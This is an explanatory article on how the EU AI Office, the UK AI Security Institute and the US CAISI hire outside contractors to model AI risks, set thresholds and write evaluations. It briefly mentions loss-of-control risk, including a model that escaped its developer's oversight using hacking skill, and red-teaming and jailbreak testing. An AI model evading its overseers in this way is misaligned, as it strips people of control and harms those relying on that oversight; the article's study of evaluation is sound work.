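# Evaluation Contractors in Government AI Risk Assessment

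## Background: who assesses AI risk for governments, and why they hire outsiders

In July 2025 the European Commission sought outside consultants to help assess the dangers of advanced general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. It filed the tender under procurement code 79419000, "evaluation consultancy services". The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced of these models because of systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the models' capabilities.

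The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, splits the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of human control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, a looser category of harms that depend on how people and institutions use a model. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps.

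A contractor on one of the five risk lots runs workshops with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The workshops must work out how harm could come about and produce thresholds, the levels at which a test result should prompt action. The contractor also builds new tests that stay private to the Commission and fits existing public ones into the same framework. It writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, takes on complex tests as needed, and regularly briefs officials on new models, incidents and methods. The Commission was therefore buying much of the reasoning in a risk assessment as well as the testing, for a total that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put at €9.08 million.

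### Who pays, who instructs and who reports

Three parties take part in an assessment of this kind. The government risk assessor is the public body that judges how dangerous a model is. The evaluation contractor is the outside organisation that the government pays to design, run or interpret the tests. The provider is the company that developed the model and puts it on the market. Money and instructions go from the assessor to the contractor, and the contractor reports back to the assessor. The provider neither pays the contractor nor chooses it, and the contractor has no authority over the provider. If a finding calls for questions, warnings or orders, those come from the government. (The Commission can also appoint independent experts under Article 92(2) of the AI Act to evaluate a model on its behalf, which is a separate legal role.)

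In the better-known arrangement, the AI company brings in the evaluator. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged in September 2026 to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators in that position have little say over their working conditions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR, an evaluation non-profit, takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free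 computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, also work inside a company at its invitation.

When a government hires an evaluator, the AI company neither pays the evaluator nor chooses it. But the contractor still needs access to the model, and if the model is unreleased and the government has no legal power to demand it, the company sets the terms of access for both the contractor and the government.

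### The basic terms

To assess whether a new AI model could help someone attack an electricity grid, an assessor starts with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the AI model could lead to harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. The steps might be finding a flaw in the grid's control software, breaking in, and causing a blackout, with an estimate of how much the AI model helps at each one. Assessors need the risk model to connect a test result, such as a high coding score, to a way people could get hurt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it could not translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling.

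A threshold is a level of measured capability or estimated risk that is meant to trigger some action. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, provides a working example in the United States. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they share it with other trusted partners.

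An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. AISI often runs its cyber evaluations as "capture the flag" exercises, in which an AI agent has to find text hidden in a target computer system and a program scores the attempt. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A model that fails the grid exercise in a chat window may pass once testers give it internet access and let it try repeatedly. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is weak or the testers put in too little effort.

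Two other methods, red-teaming and uplift studies, rely mainly on people. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail or misbehave. In one exercise, AISI gives an expert a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" to see how far the model can get with it. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In the grid case, one group of novices might plan a harmless stand-in for the attack with the model while another group has only a search engine. Both methods are slow. AISI's red-teamers usually tried each scenario once. Its staff considered uplift studies too laborious to run for every subject, so they used them to learn what level of performance in the quicker automated tests should cause concern.

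### The AI Office, AISI and CAISI

Of the three main government assessors, only the AI Office is a regulator. It alone can enforce the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and it has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, one batch covered safety, security and outside evaluation and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models, while the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.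 A contractor's test result may therefore become evidence in a case against a company, where it would face closer scrutiny from the company's lawyers than it would in a briefing to a minister.

The Office has a small staff for this. The European Commission's *European AI Office* puts it at more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, across six units, one of which is "AI Safety". The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose appointment the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The policy group Pour Demain judged the projected staffing and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power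 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models and advises on them, but has no power to block them. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The government's website lists it under the Cabinet Office, on the page *AI Security Institute*, while AISI itself still gives its home as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests models before release, by agreement with the companies, and also after release. *Early lessons*, written by its staff, describes the science of evaluation as too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

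Ministers do listen to AISI. At the end of November 2026, its directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). It was up to Burnham and his ministers to decide how to respond. They may soon have more options, because the government tabled a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal when Smith reported it.

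The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which covers voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of foreign systems. The mandate does not allow the center to fine a company or stop a release.

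Through voluntary access, CAISI had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also works with outside firms, sometimes without buying their services. Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI models, produced a 600-question chemistry test called DualChem under a joint research agreement with the centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and would have to do the analysis and make the policy decisions. He added that Scale could easily build more such tests in any field the government cared about. A contract would divide the work in the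 same way and give the supplier the same interest in getting more of it.

CAISI's position has become less secure since the spring. The June executive order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models cross the classified threshold, and gave NIST's director a consulting role. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the centre lacked permanent legal standing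 in June, when the House Science Committee advanced a bill to provide it. For now CAISI is best understood as a technical testing body whose influence depends on what other parts of the administration ask of it.

### Why governments hire outside

The most obvious reason governments hire outsiders is a shortage of experts. Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Assessing the five risks in the EU tender requires chemists, biologists, hackers and specialists in persuasion, and few public bodies could keep all of them on staff. Governments sometimes need help even to find such experts. When DSIT bought support for the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science, its *International Resource* (2025) asked for a specialist organisation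 able to "identify, source and recruit the experts".

Pay makes the shortage worse, though the public evidence for this is thin. The clearest case is Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who moved across the United States and gave up Anthropic equity to direct CAISI. He lost the post after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. One appointment that ended for political reasons proves little about salaries, but it does suggest what a specialist may have to give up to leave industry for government. A contractor can set its own pay, and its staff need not give up their careers for a post that a minister can take away.

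Some of the necessary knowledge is also secret. AISI noted that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about how harm could be caused and who might cause it. Governments hold much of that information themselves, so they need outside technical experts with security clearances and secure facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the United States use federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the defence and security agencies. Their agreements with the agencies restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for income. Under the proposal, the centres would check the NSA's judgement about which models cross its threshold, and cleared officials would keep the final decision.

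Another reason to hire outsiders is that AI companies control the testing schedule. AISI's early testing plan had three tiers. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. A worrying or surprising result would trigger another one to two weeks of manual work. If the concern held up, several weeks of full red-teaming would follow, perhaps with an uplift study. The need for experts therefore rises sharply when a result is worrying or surprising, then falls. A permanent team large enough for the peaks would be idle for much of the year.

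Government buyers have set up contracts that let them bring in outside help as needed. The Commission's tender includes "ad hoc and on demand services" for complex evaluations. In Britain, a contract notice from DSIT (2025) shows that AISI bought research consultancy for the period from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025 through a purchasing system that suppliers had already joined. In DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, AISI later announced plans for a standing arrangement with several suppliers of research on advanced AI. Signing up suppliers in advance means officials don't have to run a full tender for each new model.

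Hiring outsiders for this work raises two concerns. If a contractor has written the risk model, built the test and proposed the threshold, the government's official finding may be the contractor's judgement. And because a contract fixes much of the work in advance while AI models and testing methods keep changing, officials may rely on an assessment of models that companies have already replaced.

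## What governments have bought: contracts in the EU, the UK and the US

### The EU's six lots

The Commission set a planned value for each lot of its tender (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032) before any supplier had bid. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong for AI safety researchers who might apply, lists these values. SamuelK works for a company that helps others bid for EU contracts. The lot for cyber offence had the largest planned value, and the lot for agent-testing software had the smallest.

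| Lot | Subject | Planned value | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini, with Wavestone and LNE |
| 3 | Loss of human control | €1.8 million | Not established |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead not established; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
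| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not established |

These values add up to the €9.08 million that the European Commission announced in spring 2025. By 10 July, when it opened the call for bids, the Commission had raised its estimate to €9.33 million. SamuelK's list, posted ten days later, still used the older figures, so the extra €250,000 could belong to any of the lots. Both totals are estimates from before the bids came in. FAR.AI, SecureBio and Technopolis gave no prices when they announced their wins, and the Commission may have agreed to pay them less than it estimated. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to *Dispatch from Brussels*,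 a policy bulletin from the trade association techUK.

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, leads Lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a team of six organisations. FAR.AI contributes red-teaming, SecureBio provides expertise on biological threats, and SaferAI works on risk modelling and governance. The other three are subcontractors with narrower roles. GovAI models threats, Nemesys Insights advises on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Equistamp engineers the tests. SecureBio's announcement (2026) lists the subcontractors as consortium members, but legally a subcontractor works for the consortium and has no contract of its own with the Commission.

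The planned €1.8 million has to cover three years, which leaves €600,000 a year for six organisations. Split equally, that would give each €100,000 a year, which might pay for one experienced specialist. The consortium has promised work ranging from risk modelling workshops to regular briefings. SecureBio plans to fit its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework, which can save some effort, and to write new tests where current ones leave gaps.

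Lot 5 went to Technopolis Group, a research and consulting firm that advises public bodies. The firm had already worked for the AI Office on the first Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, it will develop risk models and evaluations to support enforcement of the Act. Its partners include TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. The project runs to the end of 2028, with a planned budget of about €400,000 a year.

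Capgemini, a French IT and consulting company, leads the largest lot, which covers cyber offence. It works with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. LNE certifies measuring instruments, so it has long experience of making tests repeatable, which few AI evaluators have.

Lots 3, 4 and 6, which together account for 45% of the tender's planned value, are much harder to trace. FAR.AI disclosed that it would do red-teaming on harmful manipulation as a subcontractor on Lot 4, but did not name the lead contractor. The announcements by FAR.AI, SecureBio and Technopolis do not name the winners of Lots 3 and 6.

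### From first notice to first meeting

The Commission published its first notice of the tender in April 2025, opened the call on 10 July and closed it on 25 August. Bidders had a little over six weeks to form teams and write proposals. SamuelK's company scheduled a webinar for 18 August, a week before the deadline, where organisations still looking for partners could find others to bid with.

FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026, SecureBio on 3 February and Technopolis Group on 6 February, while the Capgemini group's selection became public only in November. None of these is a signing date. Technopolis had already held its inception meeting with the AI Office in January, and FAR.AI gave the length of its project but not the start date. It is also unclear from the November announcement how long Capgemini had already been working.

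The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, expected the contractors to help build the Office's oversight system before the Act's enforcement deadlines. Technopolis had about seven months to do so after the inception meeting, which took place nine months after the Commission's first notice.

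### The UK's separate purchases

The UK's science department, DSIT, has bought evaluation work through separate contracts. Its notices describe individual purchases in more detail than the winners of the EU contracts have. Four of these notices show the range of what it has bought.

| Supplier | Task | Value | Bids | Procedure | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | £107,167, later £160,750 | 1 | Direct award | February to May 2024 |
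| Smarter Society | Running a fund to source evaluations | £2.3 million | Not stated | Call-off from a purchasing system | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Faculty | Threat models for attacks on AI safeguards | £298,630 | Not stated | Not stated | November 2024 to March 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £2.5 million initially, £5 million in total | 18 | Call-off from a purchasing system | From July 2025 |

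In a call-off, a department buys from suppliers already on an approved list, usually after a short competition among them. AISI has also bought work outside these four contracts, including benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and research on critical infrastructure by RAND Europe, a policy institute.

The red-teaming contract is the oldest and smallest of the four. DSIT said in *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* that it had held no competition because only Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute, could supply the service "owing to technical reasons". It did not describe those reasons. It gave price as the award criterion, although there was no second bid. The price then rose by 50%, which took the contract over the threshold for mandatory publication on Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts, so DSIT issued a second notice.

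DSIT (2024) first published the award of this contract with the wrong supplier and company number, and corrected them in April, two months into the work. One of the two notices lists Turing Innovations as a small or medium-sized business, but the other does not. Neither mentions AISI, so a search of the records for the institute by name would miss the purchase.

AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations it could run, and it put £2.3 million into a fund for outside organisations to create them. DSIT contracted Smarter Society to administer the fund as a middleman between the government and the people who wrote the tests. Bids closed on 9 October 2024, and DSIT awarded the contract twelve days later. The contract ended on 31 March 2025, so Smarter Society had just over five months to get the money to evaluators and the evaluations back to AISI.

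At about the same time, AISI hired Faculty, a London AI company, to help it work out how attackers might get past a model's safeguards. According to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), Faculty was to improve threat models and classifications of attacks that AISI's Safeguards Team had already drawn up. A second DSIT notice has the same title, dates and starting value, but names the supplier as Faculty Science and gives an upper value of £900,000 instead of £600,000. The two notices may describe one contract or two, so it is risky to add up AISI's spending from such records.

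The largest of the four contracts is with the British arm of Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit. AISI hired it to research and evaluate models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized businesses. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price 20% and social value 10%, so a bidder with expertise could beat a much cheaper one.

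The official form lists this contract under the same heading as the Turing one, an award "without prior publication of a call for competition". Turing Innovations was the only bidder for its contract. For the Rethink Priorities contract, DSIT invited bids through an existing purchasing system for AI suppliers rather than advertising to everyone. The heading alone therefore does not distinguish a direct award from a contest among 18 bidders.

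The four contracts total between £5.3 million and £7.8 million, depending on how much of the Rethink Priorities contract AISI uses. The upper figure is close to the planned value of the whole EU tender. Both figures exclude the £720,000 contract that DSIT awarded for the International AI Safety Report, which was not evaluation work. But the British money was to be spent faster. Smarter Society's £2.3 million was for five months, whereas FAR.AI's team has €1.8 million for three years.

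### What CAISI has disclosed

SecureBio called the Commission's award its second major government contract for biological evaluations when it announced the win, after one from CAISI in the US. It did not give the CAISI contract's value or date, or describe the work. CAISI took that name in June 2025, so the contract probably dates from between then and February 2026, unless SecureBio was using the new name for a contract signed with the centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute.

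CAISI's other known arrangements are mostly cooperation agreements, such as the one with Scale AI that produced the DualChem chemistry test. The centre has also signed testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CIO Dive reported that these would let it evaluate models before and after release. The terms now include directives from the commerce secretary and from President Trump's AI Action Plan. Because these companies are providers, the agreements cover access to models and do not show how much of the testing CAISI's staff do themselves or pass to outside evaluators.

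Cost may explain part of this pattern. A contract the size of the Commission's Lot 1 would take roughly a fifth of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. A research agreement costs the centre much less but produces fewer public records, since there may be no bids, price or award to report.

### Three ways of buying

The Commission organised its purchase by type of risk. One team handles each risk for about three years, from the first workshop through to the tests and briefings. This means officials deal with few suppliers, and the people who write a test know the risk model behind it. The drawback is that the risks overlap. Skill at breaking into computers, for example, matters for both cyber offence and loss of control, since a model that escaped its developer's oversight might use it. Two teams could easily measure that skill in different ways. The Commission also asked for a reporting template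 in each of the five risk lots, and these could be hard to compare unless the AI Office aligns them. FAR.AI is on both Lot 1 and Lot 4, which may help a little.

AISI has kept control of the overall risk assessment and contracted out parts of it. Faculty worked on threat models that AISI already had, and Smarter Society's fund added tests to a collection that AISI already ran. This arrangement lets a buyer change suppliers every few months and respond quickly to new concerns. Faculty started work eight weeks after the bid deadline, while Technopolis's first meeting took place more than four months after the EU deadline.

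Short contracts also have a drawback, because each new supplier has to learn what AISI needs, and some of that knowledge is lost when the contract ends. The Smarter Society and Faculty contracts both ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British government's financial year, which suggests that the budget calendar influenced their length at least as much as the work did. AISI seems to be moving towards longer relationships with suppliers. Its Rethink Priorities contract can double in value, and it plans to set up a standing arrangement with several research suppliers.

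The American approach commits the least money and relies most on goodwill. It suits a small centre with good access to AI companies, and it can produce a useful test at little public expense. But an unpaid partner has no contractual duty to keep a test up to date or to set aside other work in an emergency. The American approach is also the hardest of the three for outsiders to examine. Britain publishes prices and sometimes the number of bidders. The European Commission published detailed plans, and several contract winners have named their partners. The SecureBio award shows that CAISI also pays for evaluations, but not how much it pays or for which tests.

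### Who gets the work

SamuelK warned in July 2025 that new EU tenders on AI went to "the same standard consultants", who knew the paperwork but had little interest in the problem. The results only partly support this. The Lot 1 team consists entirely of safety organisations and technical specialists. Consultancies lead Lots 2 and 5, but they brought in a testing laboratory, a research institute and academics. In Britain, Rethink Priorities won against 17 other bidders.

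The suppliers fall roughly into three groups. Non-profits such as FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and Rethink Priorities developed out of concern about advanced AI and work mainly on its risks. Consultancies and technology companies, including Capgemini, Technopolis and Faculty, are used to working for governments and can supply project managers as well as analysts. LNE, TNO and the Alan Turing Institute's subsidiary have backgrounds in national laboratories and public research. Smarter Society fits none of these groups because it won a contract to distribute money.

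Consortia are common partly because a small specialist can rarely meet a large buyer's requirements alone. SamuelK, who prepares bids, advised that an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner for EU work, while one with 15 to 50 might manage by itself. He added that every bidder would need at least one significant earlier project. These are rules of thumb, not the Commission's formal criteria, but they help to explain why a company like Equistamp appears as a subcontractor, and why a research group with deep knowledge of one risk may reach the Commission only through a larger firm.

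When a reader asked whether organisations outside the EU could bid, SamuelK replied that it depended on the country, and quoted guidance that the access rules did not apply to subcontractors. A foreign evaluator that could not sign a contract with the Commission might therefore do much of the testing as a subcontractor, provided that it passed the checks on sanctions and exclusion.

Previous work also helps bidders. Technopolis had already served the AI Office, and SecureBio could cite its award from CAISI. AISI has tried to widen the field. In DSIT's *AI Strategic Business Partner*, it described contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations as a way to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". The 18 bids for the Rethink Priorities contract suggest that many organisations want this work, but they don't show how many could do it well.

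For now, some contractors serve more than one government. SecureBio works for the Commission, has worked for CAISI, and also tests models for OpenAI. If two governments reach the same conclusion about a model's biological capabilities, they may have used tests from the same supplier, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it appears. One advantage of shared suppliers is that results from Brussels and Washington are easier to compare when they come from the same test.

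### What the notices leave out

Public records show who won a contract more clearly than what the government received. The Rethink Priorities notice describes the work as "high quality research and evaluations" for decision-makers and names no tests. It lists a total value twice the initial estimate without explaining the difference, and states that the contract includes no options. Faculty's notice comes with an order form, but DSIT redacted it. The *AI Strategic Business Partner* notice lists the value as £0, which is almost certainly not what AISI expected to spend on a series of partners.

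Outsiders also cannot trace the money past the first supplier. FAR.AI and SecureBio describe who does what on Lot 1 but not how they divide the budget, so it is unclear whether most of it pays for biological tests, workshops or red-teaming. The Smarter Society contract notice does not even name the organisations that wrote the evaluations, so a reader has no names with which to look up their expertise or other clients.

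Ownership of the tests is also unclear in the British contracts. The notices for Turing Innovations, Smarter Society and Rethink Priorities contain no terms on whether a supplier may reuse a test or sell it to someone else, whereas the Commission's new tests are to stay private to it. Reuse and resale affect price, but they could also let AI companies see a test in advance, which can make it much less useful as a check on their models.

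Award notices also tend to appear before the work is done, so they rarely record whether the buyer was satisfied. DSIT could have included results in its notice for Smarter Society, which it published on 9 October 2025, almost a year after making the award and six months after the contract ended. But the notice did not include the number of evaluations produced for the £2.3 million.

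## How contractors turn a risk into a test result

The tasks in the European Commission's tender run from a general worry about AI to a test score, and then to regular updates. The contractor's share of each task varies between the five risk lots. The outputs in this table come from the tender, and the inputs are what a contractor would need to produce them.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
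| Risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office | Expert knowledge, past incidents, earlier test results | A risk model and a set of scenarios |
| Setting thresholds | The risk model and a view of how much risk is tolerable | Levels at which a result should prompt action |
| Writing new tests | Scenarios and subject experts | Tests private to the Commission |
| Fitting in public tests | Existing tests and their published results | A link from each test to a part of the risk model |
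| Reference procedure and reporting template | The finished tests | Instructions for running them and a standard form for results |
| Red-teaming and uplift studies, on demand | A question about a particular model, plus testers or volunteers | Evidence of what people can do with the model |
| Regular briefings | News of models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation techniques | Updates that add to the AI Office's own monitoring |

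For sociotechnical risks, Technopolis Group will also design a "technical compliance toolkit", though it has not explained what the toolkit will contain.

### From a worry to a threshold

Suppose participants in a workshop on cyber offence choose a scenario in which an inexperienced attacker uses an AI model to disrupt the electricity grid's control software. They divide the attack into steps and then try to quantify it.

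*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One, which Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and colleagues published in 2025, multiplies how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a success causes. If people make ten attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs €50 million, the expected damage is 10 × 0.02 × €50 million, or €10 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises by €5 million, to €15 million a year. In practice, experts give ranges instead of single numbers. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from those ranges and produces a spread of possible damages.

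The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Modellers can include the grid's defences in the diagram and calculate the chance that the overall risk exceeds a set limit. However, a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack and attackers responding.

Both methods need data, but the data are poor. Public records of software vulnerabilities typically do not show whether an attacker used AI. Experts can fill the gaps with estimates, but few people know both the subject and how AI models behave in practice.

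Workshops typically fail by leaving out scenarios, which makes the total risk estimate too low. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk.

Modellers can also underestimate risk by treating the steps of an attack as independent. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If a single skill decides all three, the chance could be as high as 50%. AI models that are good at one step are often good at the others, so independence is a doubtful assumption. The assumption is also hard to avoid, because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

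The workshop then has to set a threshold. Older industries often define theirs in terms of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AI companies usually set thresholds on capability instead, such as matching experts on a test. Capability is easier to measure, but it doesn't account for how many people would attempt an attack or how well the target is defended. Unless someone shows how the threshold relates to harm, officials will struggle to justify the actions it triggers.

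Some thresholds compare a new model with an older one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a gradual increase in risk, because each model may look only slightly riskier than the last. The AI Security Institute hopes eventually to attach a set of tests to every threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it.

### How a supplier writes a test

AISI's chemistry and biology contracts allow a supplier to write much of a test. DSIT's award notice *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records that the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte won £400,000 to build a suite of automated tests covering the full range of relevant capabilities. Deloitte won a further £950,000 in February 2025, against two other bidders. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the supplier writes questions and grading rubrics, and provides experts to answer the questions and to grade answers.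 AISI gives "detailed guidance" for each deliverable. Deloitte was likely to subcontract 9% of the work, for laboratory studies.

The original call for bids, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), also asked for help with uplift studies, "compliance evaluations" and checking automated graders. In results from May 2024, AISI (2024) used "compliance" to mean whether a model goes along with a harmful request, and measured this separately from whether the answer was correct.

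The notices do not include AISI's guidance to Deloitte, but two AISI staff, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, published the institute's general method in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. A writer starts with the risk model and considers who would ask the AI model the question. A layperson's question might include a common misconception, while a specialist's might combine several fields. The writer also avoids anything that a simple web search would answer or that the model may have memorised in training. A common mistake is to write exam questions, which can be hard without resembling anything a person in the scenario would ask.

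The rubric describes correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and it has to match the question closely. For example, if the rubric requires two items from a list of five, the question must ask for two, or the grader will mark down good answers that give only one. AISI usually has people or AI systems answer the draft questions, then revises both the questions and the rubrics, and repeats this two or three times.

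Answers run from 100 to 400 words, and having experts grade them all would be too slow and expensive. AISI therefore uses another AI model as the grader and compares its marks with those of experts, who typically have PhDs. Experts grade 50 answers on each test from any model that is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. AISI measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its finished tests typically score between 0.75 and 0.90, so some marks are still disputed.

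The human baseline also depends on who is tested, how much time they have, and whether they can use the web. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do, while novices in a hurry are closer to an average user without AI. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reported that experts in AISI's early tests had web access and up to an hour to answer the same questions as the models. Three of the five models performed about as well as the experts on more than 600 questions.

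Even the payment scheme can distort a baseline. AISI tried paying people for each answer, with a bonus for correct ones, and some typed a short wrong answer whenever a question looked too hard. If that lowers the expert score, and the threshold equals that score, a model can cross the threshold because some experts didn't try to answer the hard questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it very helpful to agree on the details of the baseline with the people who will use the results, so that everyone knows whether beating it would be a cause for concern.

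In the EU, SecureBio will do quality checks and establish expert baselines for the biological tests in Lot 1. Keeping new tests private to the Commission helps keep the answers out of AI models' training data. But fewer outsiders can then spot a bad question or a faulty rubric, so these internal checks have to catch more of the mistakes.

### Public tests and a standard way to report

A contractor that uses a public test doesn't have to write the questions, but still has to decide which part of the risk model the test informs. Most existing tests compare AI models under simple, controlled conditions. According to Jackson and colleagues, these tests are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely people are to use it or how much harm they would do. The typical mistake is to include a test because scores are available, even though it measures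 something the scenario does not need.

Public tests can also become too easy. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%, and that models were rapidly overtaking expert baselines. In spring 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. A contractor that used only short questions would miss most of such progress.

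The reference procedure specifies how to run each test, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompting can change a score considerably, so two contractors could test the same model with the same questions and get different scores. The reporting template should therefore record how the testers ran the test as well as the score. According to Jackson and colleagues, the field has no standard template.

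The AI Security Institute goes further and approves a draft of the report before testing begins. The draft describes the risk model, the scoring, the elicitation approach and the kind of headline statements to expect. Testers choose the final prompts once they have access to the model. Approving a draft first makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the result, which would help the AI Office if a company challenged a finding.

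### Studies on demand and regular briefings

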